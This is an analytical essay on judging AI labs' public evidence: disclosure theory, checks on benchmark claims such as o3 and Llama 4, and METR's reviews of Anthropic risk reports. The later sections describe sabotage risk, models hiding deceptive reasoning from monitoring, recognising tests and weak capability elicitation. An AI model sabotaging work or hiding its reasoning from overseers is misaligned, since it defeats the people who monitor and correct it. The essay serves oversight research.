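Publishing evidence often hurts a lab, most obviously when competitors can learn from it. In 1983, Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the theory, which changes the result considerably.

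Suppose that publishing costs a lab the equivalent of 10 points. A lab with a score of 90 that publishes ends up with 80, which is still much better than being taken for average. A lab with a score of 15 would end up with 5, so it may prefer to keep quiet. There must be some cut-off, *t*, below which labs stay silent. Scores are evenly spread, so the silent labs have an average score of *t*/2, and outsiders will assume this about each of them. A lab exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

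*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

Every lab scoring below 20 stays silent, and outsiders correctly assume that the silent labs average 10. A lab scoring 19 would like to distinguish itself from one scoring 2, but it would lose more than it gained by proving the difference, so unravelling stops there.

The cut-off is always twice the cost. If publishing costs 25 points, half the labs stay silent and their average is 25. At a cost of 50, no lab publishes. The average for silent labs is then 50, the same as for labs in general, so a lab's silence is not evidence of anything.

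Readers should consider how much a lab would lose by publishing the specific information that is missing. A lab can easily state how many times it ran a test, on what date, and whether it changed the scoring halfway through. These details wouldn't help a competitor or an attacker much, so a lab that leaves them out after several requests gives readers some reason to doubt the result. By contrast, any lab would keep its training methods secret whether they were good or bad, so withholding them tells readers little.

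Labs have an incentive to overstate the harm that publishing evidence would do. Readers can check such a claim by seeing whether other labs publish the same kind of evidence. If three competitors report how often their models try to deceive users, a fourth can hardly claim that doing so would be ruinous.

Silent companies aren't always the worst ones. In a study of restaurants cited by Bond and Zeng (2018), Bederson and colleagues found that those with the best hygiene ratings didn't display them, while those with slightly lower ratings did, to distinguish themselves from worse ones. Perhaps a lab with an excellent reputation would also feel less need to prove its safety than one still building its reputation. Regulators shouldn't encourage such silence, since a bad lab can easily imitate it.

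### When nobody knows whether the evidence exists

Companies also withhold information that would move their share price without changing the company's future earnings, such as forecasts of annual earnings. Dye's explanation, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), is that investors often don't know whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with none.

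In this example, 100 labs have true safety scores that are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, but 25 of them have never run the test and so have no score to publish. Outsiders can't tell which labs these are. Publishing is free, and each of the other 75 labs will publish if its score is higher than what outsiders assume about a silent lab. The cut-off is about 33.

Of the 75 labs with a result, the 25 that scored below 33 keep quiet, and their average score is about 17. The 25 labs that never ran the test have an average true score of 50. The average across all 50 silent labs is therefore about 33, so a lab with exactly that score gains nothing by publishing. Outsiders can't tell which silent labs are hiding a bad result and which have no result to hide, so they have to treat them all the same.

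If only one lab in 100 had never run the test, the cut-off would fall to about 9. Silence more strongly suggests a bad result when outsiders are surer that the evidence exists. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* presents a later model in which companies similarly withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the company has received information.

An outsider can therefore learn a lot by asking whether a lab ran a test, even if the lab won't share the result. If the lab answers "Yes, but we can't discuss it," that rules out the innocent explanation for its silence, which is that it has no result to share. This is one reason it helps if an outside evaluator can confirm that evidence exists, even when the evaluator can't publish any of it.

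Anthropic's three security incidents fit Dye's model quite well. Before July 2026, outsiders had no particular reason to think that a lab's old test transcripts contained break-ins. Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review more than 141,000 transcripts, and it then encouraged other labs to do the same. Outsiders can now ask each of those labs whether it has done such a review. A lab that did one and won't discuss the findings looks much worse than it would have in June. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, found a related effect in a model of financial markets, where more public information can lead companies to volunteer more of their own.

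The model also suggests that labs have an incentive not to look for problems, because a lab that never looks can truthfully say it hasn't found any. If the risk is obvious and the test is cheap, "we haven't tested for that" should lower a reader's opinion of how careful the lab is, even though it reveals nothing about the AI model.

Some organisations try to make their silence uninformative by keeping quiet about everything. METR's staff avoid even confirming that they *don't* have access to a model. If an employee denied having access to models A and B and then declined to discuss C, a listener could guess that they had access to C.

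A company can also use a habit of saying little to cover bad news. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, showed that a reputation for saying little is valuable because it makes an audience less suspicious of any particular silence. A company can build this reputation by hiding both good and bad news, or by hiding some good news and admitting some bad news. Anthropic's admissions in July and August are to its credit, but on Grubb's account a company might make a few admissions like these and still hide worse news.

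A reader can judge whether a lab's silence is consistent by checking whether the lab is also silent about its successes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced mathematical breakthroughs by models that nobody outside the companies can use. Neither can credibly refuse to discuss those models' failures on the grounds that it never talks about unreleased models.

### Reassuring and alarming claims

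All of these models assume that outsiders can verify whatever a company publishes. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, stated this assumption openly and thought it needed defending. It often fails for AI labs. Any lab can write that its model passed an internal evaluation, whether or not it did, so that claim does little to distinguish good labs from bad ones. The pressure to publish is strongest for evidence that outsiders can check. If a lab said it had a proof of a famous theorem but hadn't released it after six months, readers would be right to stop believing the claim.

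The models also assume that everyone agrees on what good news is, but labs have several audiences who don't. Claude's 26% share of Anthropic's research, for instance, would please an investor who wants fast progress and worry an official who wants time to prepare. Bond and Zeng argue that silence can be the safest choice for someone who doesn't know what the audience wants to hear. Anthropic published its figure, but another lab might withhold its own whether it was high or low, so readers couldn't infer much from its silence.

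Reassuring claims are best judged separately from alarming ones. Suppose a lab says that its new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. If this is true, most of the evidence consists of failed attempts, which would be of little use to an attacker. The lab therefore has strong reason to publish at least a summary that experts can assess, and its silence should count against the claim.

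Now suppose the lab says that the model *can* help a novice make such a weapon. If this is true, the transcripts are dangerous and the lab should withhold them. If the lab is exaggerating to impress investors or lawmakers, it has no transcripts that support the claim, so readers see nothing in either case.

Invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident in each claim. For the reassuring claim, the reader expects the lab to publish solid evidence 80% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If no evidence appears, the reader's confidence should fall to about 18%. For the alarming claim, the reader expects publication 10% of the time if it is true and 5% if it is false, so silence should lower confidence only to about 49%.

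If the law requires a lab to report every serious incident, and the lab expects heavy penalties for hiding one, a year without reports is mildly good news. Without such a law, a year without reports could mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody looked, or that the lab decided not to say.

Many important claims are partly alarming and partly reassuring. A lab might say that a model is too dangerous to release but that its own staff can use it safely. The lab has good reason to withhold proof of the danger but much less reason to withhold all evidence of the safety, since it could at least say who tried to get past its safeguards, how long they spent and how often they succeeded. If it publishes none of that, readers should doubt that staff can use the model safely more than they doubt that it is dangerous.

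## How earlier claims fared once outsiders could test them

A lab's silence is often ambiguous, so it helps to know how labs' earlier claims turned out. Labs sometimes announce a result months before they release the model or data that others need to test it. The best-documented cases involve benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models.

### Scores on GPQA Diamond

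GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 hard science questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs get 65% of them right, while skilled non-experts get only 34% even with access to the web. Labs commonly report a model's GPQA Diamond score at launch. To check these scores, Epoch AI took the best-performing model that each of eight developers released between 2023 and 2025 and compared its published score with the score from Epoch AI's own test.

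| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

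The standard error is roughly how much a score typically varies by chance. Epoch treated its own score as the true one and divided each gap by the standard error. For GPT-5, 1.2 divided by 2.2 is about 0.55. By convention, a gap is statistically significant only if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and all eight results were between −1 and 1. Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. It also found no sign that developers had boosted their scores by running each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

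This result favors the labs, but the test would miss a modest exaggeration. With standard errors this large, a gap has to reach about four to six points before the test flags it, so a lab that added two points to every score would usually pass. Mistral never published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch's. The average gap across the seven is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0, so chance could easily explain it too.

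Epoch AI has found at least one much larger gap. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. That model isn't in the table because Epoch included only one model per developer.

Epoch thinks the ten points came from differences in how the two organisations ran the test. This is plausible, because there is no standard way to run even a multiple-choice exam. Epoch compared four popular testing programs and found that each worded the prompt differently. Their default temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are, also differed. The Decoder reports that, for benchmarks in general, Epoch thought the choices that mattered most were which company hosts the model and which scaffold is used. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in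 steps.

### o3 and Llama 4

In two well-known cases, much of the trouble was that the lab had tested something different from what it released.

OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, about four months before the public could use it. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, said that every other model scored under 2% on FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, while o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing power spent on each question. Epoch tested the public version and reported on 18 April 2025 that it scored around 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

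Chance can't explain a gap that large, because luck would typically move a 10% score by less than two points on Epoch's 290 problems. But OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and it had tuned the public model for chat and product use, according to Dataconomy (2025). Epoch's set of problems was newer and larger. OpenAI's published December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, as a news report reposted by BusinessGhana noted, so readers could have quoted both numbers then.

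Readers in December didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on them, but only verbally. Comparing o3's score on the 50 hidden problems with its score on the rest would be a weak test of whether this access helped. With only 50 problems, luck would typically move a 25% score by about six points, which could hide a modest advantage.

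Even an accurate score can be hard to interpret if the questions are secret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that some of the problems turned out to be unexpectedly simple for AI. So if a model's score jumps from 30% to 60%, the public can't tell whether the model has reached a researcher's level or has just solved the rest of the easy problems.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score was enough for second place, but it belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation and hadn't released. Meta's announcement mentioned this in small print. When LMArena added the version people could download, it ranked around 32nd.

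Meta had also privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), which gave it many chances to find one that voters liked. If all 27 were equally good and luck typically moved each score by 10 points (an invented figure), the highest-scoring one would still beat the average by about 20 points through luck alone.

Llama 4 Maverick also appears in Epoch's table. Its gap of 2.8 points is the largest there but could easily be due to chance. So the same model had a fairly accurate score on one benchmark and a very misleading one on another.

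### Accurate numbers and misleading headlines

Chan, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that labs' specific claims about benchmark scores are "almost always correct" but that their headlines often mislead.

OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on a broad test of academic knowledge. It had told GPT-4o to reason step by step, which usually raises scores, but compared it with rival models that had answered directly. When GPT-4o also answered directly, it scored 87.2%. Similarly, Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with OpenAI's figures for the original GPT-4, which was already a year old. The newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both. From using the models, Chan still thought Opus was slightly better, so Anthropic's conclusion was probably right even though its comparison was flawed.

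Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but Thomas Bloom corrected him. This time the error came from a misunderstood word rather than a bad test. Bloom's database listed a problem as "open" if he personally didn't know of a solution, and Weil took the word to mean that nobody had solved it. GPT-5 had found old papers that a specialist had missed, which is useful but a much smaller achievement than solving the problems.

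### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Labs have also claimed that a model was too dangerous to release. In February 2019, OpenAI did so with GPT-2, which could write several fairly convincing paragraphs at a time. OpenAI published only a small version and warned that people could use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had built and released a copy of about the same size.

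Outsiders could then check what GPT-2 could do, and OpenAI's description was about right. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. The danger was harder to judge. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and people have cited GPT-2 as a false alarm ever since, although OpenAI had only warned that misuse was possible. Nine months without strong evidence of misuse could mean that the model was harmless, that the delay had helped, or that nobody could recognise machine-written spam.

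Anthropic made a more testable claim in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. It said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic could describe very few. To support the total, it reported that security experts it hired had checked 198 of the model's reports and given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

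Software maintainers could check the reports about their own code. Mozilla said that Firefox 150, released the same month, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received a report listing five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities. His team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and decided that three were false alarms and the other was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing.

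These two accounts are compatible, because Firefox has far more code than curl and people had already searched curl heavily, including with other AI tools. But they show that readers shouldn't apply the 89% figure to every project. It comes from reviewers whom Anthropic chose and paid, and a project's maintainers can have quite different standards for what counts as a vulnerability.

The security company AISLE disputed how special the model was. It gave much smaller and cheaper models the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and they detected many of those flaws. That is easier than searching a whole operating system without knowing where to look, so the result doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, but it suggests that some of the achievement may have come from the search process around the model.

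The UK's AI Security Institute, which had access to Mythos Preview, tested the model's hacking ability more directly. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, doing so in only three of ten attempts. The institute warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

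Outsiders confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually capable and that many of the flaws were real. The claim of thousands of serious flaws is less certain, because it is partly extrapolated from a sample. But readers can check more of it each time a maintainer publishes a fix.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A lab can also publish data it once kept private, which lets outsiders test conclusions drawn from it even if they can't test the data itself. OpenAI did this on 22 November 2026, when it released its record of pretraining loss.

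Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it does this. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave "chocolate". You do the same for every token (a word or piece of a word), then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

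overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are ordinary per-token losses, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, admitted that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He published them anyway because he wanted labs to agree on safety limits based partly on loss.

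METR then fitted two straight lines to the data on 13 models and looked for the date when the slope changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate would lower loss as much as about five years at the old one.

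Anyone can check METR's arithmetic because the data points are public. The sevenfold figure depends quite heavily on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's own range was about fourfold to tenfold.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check the data points, because OpenAI measured the losses on its private code and most of the models' pretrained versions aren't public. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several doubts. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison if the company didn't correct for it. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts this.

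Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress. Outsiders could partly test this objection on other models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models with downloadable weights on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three measures were strongly correlated, and choosing a different one hardly changed the main result. This is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's models, but it makes the objection less worrying.

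The most important disagreement is about why the loss fell faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. If so, the sudden drop came from two years of ordinary human research taking effect at once, and the sevenfold ratio mostly compares a recovery with the slump before it. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

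Some evidence supports this. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, and Techkoll reports that it also seems to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

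Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining that teaches a model to solve problems and write working code. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Ivanov found that, among models with the same loss, scores on such an index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate of 13.3 for models with downloadable weights.

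If AI as a whole had started to improve seven times as fast, capability indexes should show it. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a matching speed-up. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer, and that using it better would raise a model's benchmark scores without changing its loss. It is reasonable to believe that OpenAI's models improved much faster than before at predicting code in 2026, but the claim that AI progress in general sped up sevenfold deserves much less confidence.

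### Why there is no clean base rate

In these cases the reported numbers mostly held up. When a claim went wrong, the cause was usually the test conditions, as with o3 and Llama 4, or the interpretation, as with the Erdős problems. A reader who sees a surprising score should therefore ask which version of the model the lab tested, how much computing it used and how many attempts it made, before asking whether the lab invented the number.

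Counting failures among famous cases is a poor way to estimate how often labs mislead people, because those cases are famous largely for having gone wrong. Suppose outsiders test 500 lab claims and find that 25 are badly misleading. Journalists write about 20 of those 25 and only five of the 475 good ones. Someone who knew only the famous cases would think that 80% of claims were misleading, when the true figure is 5%.

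Epoch's comparison is better because Epoch chose its models by a rule. But eight is a small sample. If 31% of all published GPQA scores were badly wrong, a sample of eight would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The labs also knew that anyone could test these models, so they had a stronger reason to be accurate than they have with a model that nobody else will ever use.

Some cases are also hard to score. One could count the o3 claim as false because the public model got 10%, or as true because Chen mentioned the special settings and OpenAI published the lower score. Reasonable people could get quite different failure rates from the same list.

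A track record can also go out of date. Seven months after the Erdős episode of October 2025, an internal OpenAI model settled a famous geometry problem. A reader who dismissed that claim because of the earlier mistake would have been wrong. OpenAI's models had changed far more than its press habits, so the mistake was weak evidence of what the new model could do.

### Benchmark scores and safety claims

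A lab's record of accurately reporting benchmark scores is only weak evidence that its safety claims are true. GPQA is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so anyone with access to the model can check its score. A claim that a model is safe is harder to check because it covers everything the model might do, including in situations nobody has thought to test.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 conversations. A lab that tests it in 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and can honestly report a perfect result. Over ten million conversations with the public, the model would do something dangerous about 1,000 times. An outsider who repeated the lab's test would probably get the same perfect result, so agreement between them would be much less reassuring than it is for an exam score.

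Labs may be tempted to use lenient methods, such as extra computing or a favourable prompt, to show that a model is capable. When they want to show that it is harmless, they may instead be tempted to use strict statistics, which make a harmful effect harder to establish.

Chan gives an example from OpenAI's test of whether GPT-4 could help people make biological weapons. The test covered five steps, such as obtaining the materials and growing the agent. Experts with access to GPT-4 did better on all five, and students did better on three. OpenAI then applied a standard correction for running several tests at once. With five separate tests and the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, so the correction lowers the threshold for each test to 1%. OpenAI reported that none of the improvements was statistically significant after this correction.

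Chan argues that the correction was a mistake, because the five steps are parts of a single task. When the improvements are added together, the effect is statistically significant for people with some expertise. Chan could make this argument only because OpenAI had described how it analysed the results. Someone who saw only the conclusion would have had no reason to question it, and might have trusted it more on hearing that OpenAI had used a stricter standard than usual.

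## Comparing a lab's public report with its private evidence

Labs usually report their scores accurately, but an accurate score can still be poor evidence for the conclusion a lab draws from it. A safety document may contain hundreds of results but only a sentence or two on the conclusion an official cares about, such as that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. The reader should check whether the lab states its evidence for that conclusion, says what result would have changed it, and explains why the evidence supports it. This doesn't require access to the lab, because the reader is only comparing one part of the document with another.

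### Scores without explanations

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, implying that they couldn't do so yet. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was nearing its limit, and on the others OpenAI's models matched human experts or did much better. Those sound like the scores of a model that could be dangerous. There may be a good reason to think otherwise, since growing a pathogen takes practical skills that a written test can't measure. But OpenAI didn't explain how it reached its conclusion, or say what scores would have changed it.

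Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in the same area. It published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether DeepMind thought the model knew less than an expert, or thought that even an expert-level model would be safe. The difference matters for the next model, which will probably score higher.

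Anthropic left a similar gap in reporting its hacking tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of three tests on simulated computer networks. Anthropic then reported that the newer Claude Opus 4 did generally better on all three, but it gave no scores and said it had ruled out dangerous capabilities. A model that improves on two passes out of three is probably quite capable, so readers needed to know why Anthropic didn't consider it dangerous.

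It also helps to read a lab's previous report. When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it said that one of its biology benchmarks had become too easy to be useful for ruling out danger. It later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on that benchmark, without mentioning that it had stopped trusting the test.

A low score is reassuring only if the lab tried hard to get a high one. Researchers call this elicitation, which includes giving a model the right tools, enough time and several attempts. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 from the model before it. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but the two testers' scores for the older model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models.

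Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The increase isn't surprising, because a model that succeeds 15% of the time has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Retries matter because someone misusing a model can usually try again. On one set of Meta's hacking tests, other researchers raised a model's score from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. Meta's conclusion that the model wasn't dangerous was still right, but its tests hadn't shown that.

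Anthropic now publishes risk reports that argue for a conclusion step by step, and it has let METR compare several of them with private evidence. But as late as September 2026, Cotra wrote that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Tests meant to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous have also become less useful as models have improved. Once a model can do everything they test, the lab has to rely on other evidence, such as a staff survey or internal data, which is much harder for outsiders to check than a test score.

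### The sabotage report of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote its first risk report of this kind, a pilot about sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions, such as poisoning a future model's training data, that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

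METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's conclusion. METR had read the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4's behavior. It judged the redactions small and reasonable, and noted that Anthropic had marked each one in the public text. Readers could therefore be fairly sure that nothing was missing elsewhere.

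Much of the private evidence was Anthropic's answers to METR's questions. METR listed the assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked Anthropic to confirm or reject each one with a short explanation. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to keep deceptive thoughts out of its written reasoning. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, presumably so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation, but had interviewed only one by the time it published the review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but one interview is a weak check on a large organisation.

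METR's questions uncovered a mistake. Anthropic's case depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, which is useful only if the model writes down what it is considering. If training penalises a model for writing suspicious thoughts, it may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

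This is to Anthropic's credit, but it also shows that a lab can be wrong about its own model without trying to deceive anyone. Someone at the company had confirmed a claim that a closer look called into question, and nobody outside could have found the mistake from the public report. A reader should treat a lab's written assurance as testimony, even when it appears in a technical document.

METR had to take some of Anthropic's evidence on trust. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model, partly on the basis of its effective compute, an estimate of how much computing a developer would have needed to get the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic gave METR the estimates and explained some of the method, but METR couldn't directly verify them. Because the estimates were redacted from the public report, readers have to rely on METR's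 assessment of figures it took from Anthropic. The only other redactions that mattered to METR's assessment were some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

METR's remaining disagreements were mostly about reasoning rather than missing facts. METR thought Opus 4 might have misaligned habits that it didn't need to put into words, so a search of its written reasoning would miss them, and that it might recognise a test without mentioning it. These points only slightly lowered METR's confidence, because Opus 4's capabilities were so limited. That was a good reason in 2025, but it gets weaker as new models become more capable.

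METR also recommended that Anthropic state which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. So even a report written as a careful argument did not fully identify the evidence its conclusion depended on.

Anthropic fixed many of the problems METR found in its argument before the public saw it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant problems, while the published review lists nine minor and three significant ones. A few problems on the published list were new. Anthropic knew METR would review its report, so a lab's unreviewed report probably has at least as many problems as this one had at first.

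### A survey with one answer missing

Anthropic's next risk report, published in February 2026, had a section on automated R&D, the possibility that AI takes over research and development and progress becomes too fast to control. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and cited a survey of how its staff used the model.

METR reviewed this section in May and thought the survey provided little evidence because too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are bad at answering this sort of question accurately. Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a negative one.

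A single answer can matter in a small survey. If a lab asks 16 people whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and 15 say no and one doesn't answer, the lab would be wrong to report that all 16 said no. The person who didn't answer may have been busy, or may have thought the answer was yes and not wanted to say so. Even if all 16 had said no, that would be weak evidence, because a sample that small could easily miss a minority who would say yes.

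The survey also covered too narrow a danger. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it, and that this could contribute to the same risk. So a survey could correctly show that the model can't replace a researcher but miss a speedup large enough to add to the risk.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. This included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report.

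Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would get the wrong impression of the report, because Anthropic's conclusion was right but Anthropic hadn't shown that it was. The difference between being right and having shown it is especially important for an unreleased model. Thousands of users outside the company had the chance to notice if Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job. When only the lab's staff can use a model, a lack of public reports isn't evidence of what it can't do, so the lab's own argument has to be good enough without them.

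According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. The report contained no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. The sabotage report marked each gap, so readers could see where something was missing. When a lab only summarises its evidence, there are no deleted passages to mark, so a report with no redactions can leave out more evidence than one with dozens.

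METR published two versions of its review because Anthropic planned to correct the report. It recommended that readers use the original, which describes the report as METR first received it. This is good practice because, if METR had published only the updated review, few people would have learned about the missing answer.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August 2026 Anthropic was much less sure that AI wasn't transforming its research. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's next risk report, which covered February to July, still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because models had reached the maximum score on its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though Anthropic didn't yet believe it was twice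 as fast.

Anthropic's public wording was "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR also read the private version, where Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators in that version corresponded to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

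The public sentence was consistent with the estimate of 1.97, which is less than two. But most people who read that something has "not yet" doubled would imagine a figure well short of two, perhaps 1.5, and assume that the writer was fairly sure. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure), there would be about a 46% chance that the true value was above two. Anthropic thought the estimate was probably too high, but lowering it to 1.85 would still leave a chance of about 31%. Few readers would guess from the public wording that the chance could be that high.

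Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also uses a factor of two in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs. A reader who hears "less than two" will think the threshold is some way off, while one who hears "roughly two" would ask whether Anthropic has already reached it.

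METR's review of this section, published on 5 November, called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra notes that in the same week Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already met that threshold.

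Concern about competitors seems unlikely to explain the public wording, because a rival would gain almost nothing from learning that Anthropic's speed-up is "about two" rather than "significant, but less than two". Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as wanting to state only what it was confident about. But confidence in the public claim was lower in the private report than readers would have guessed.

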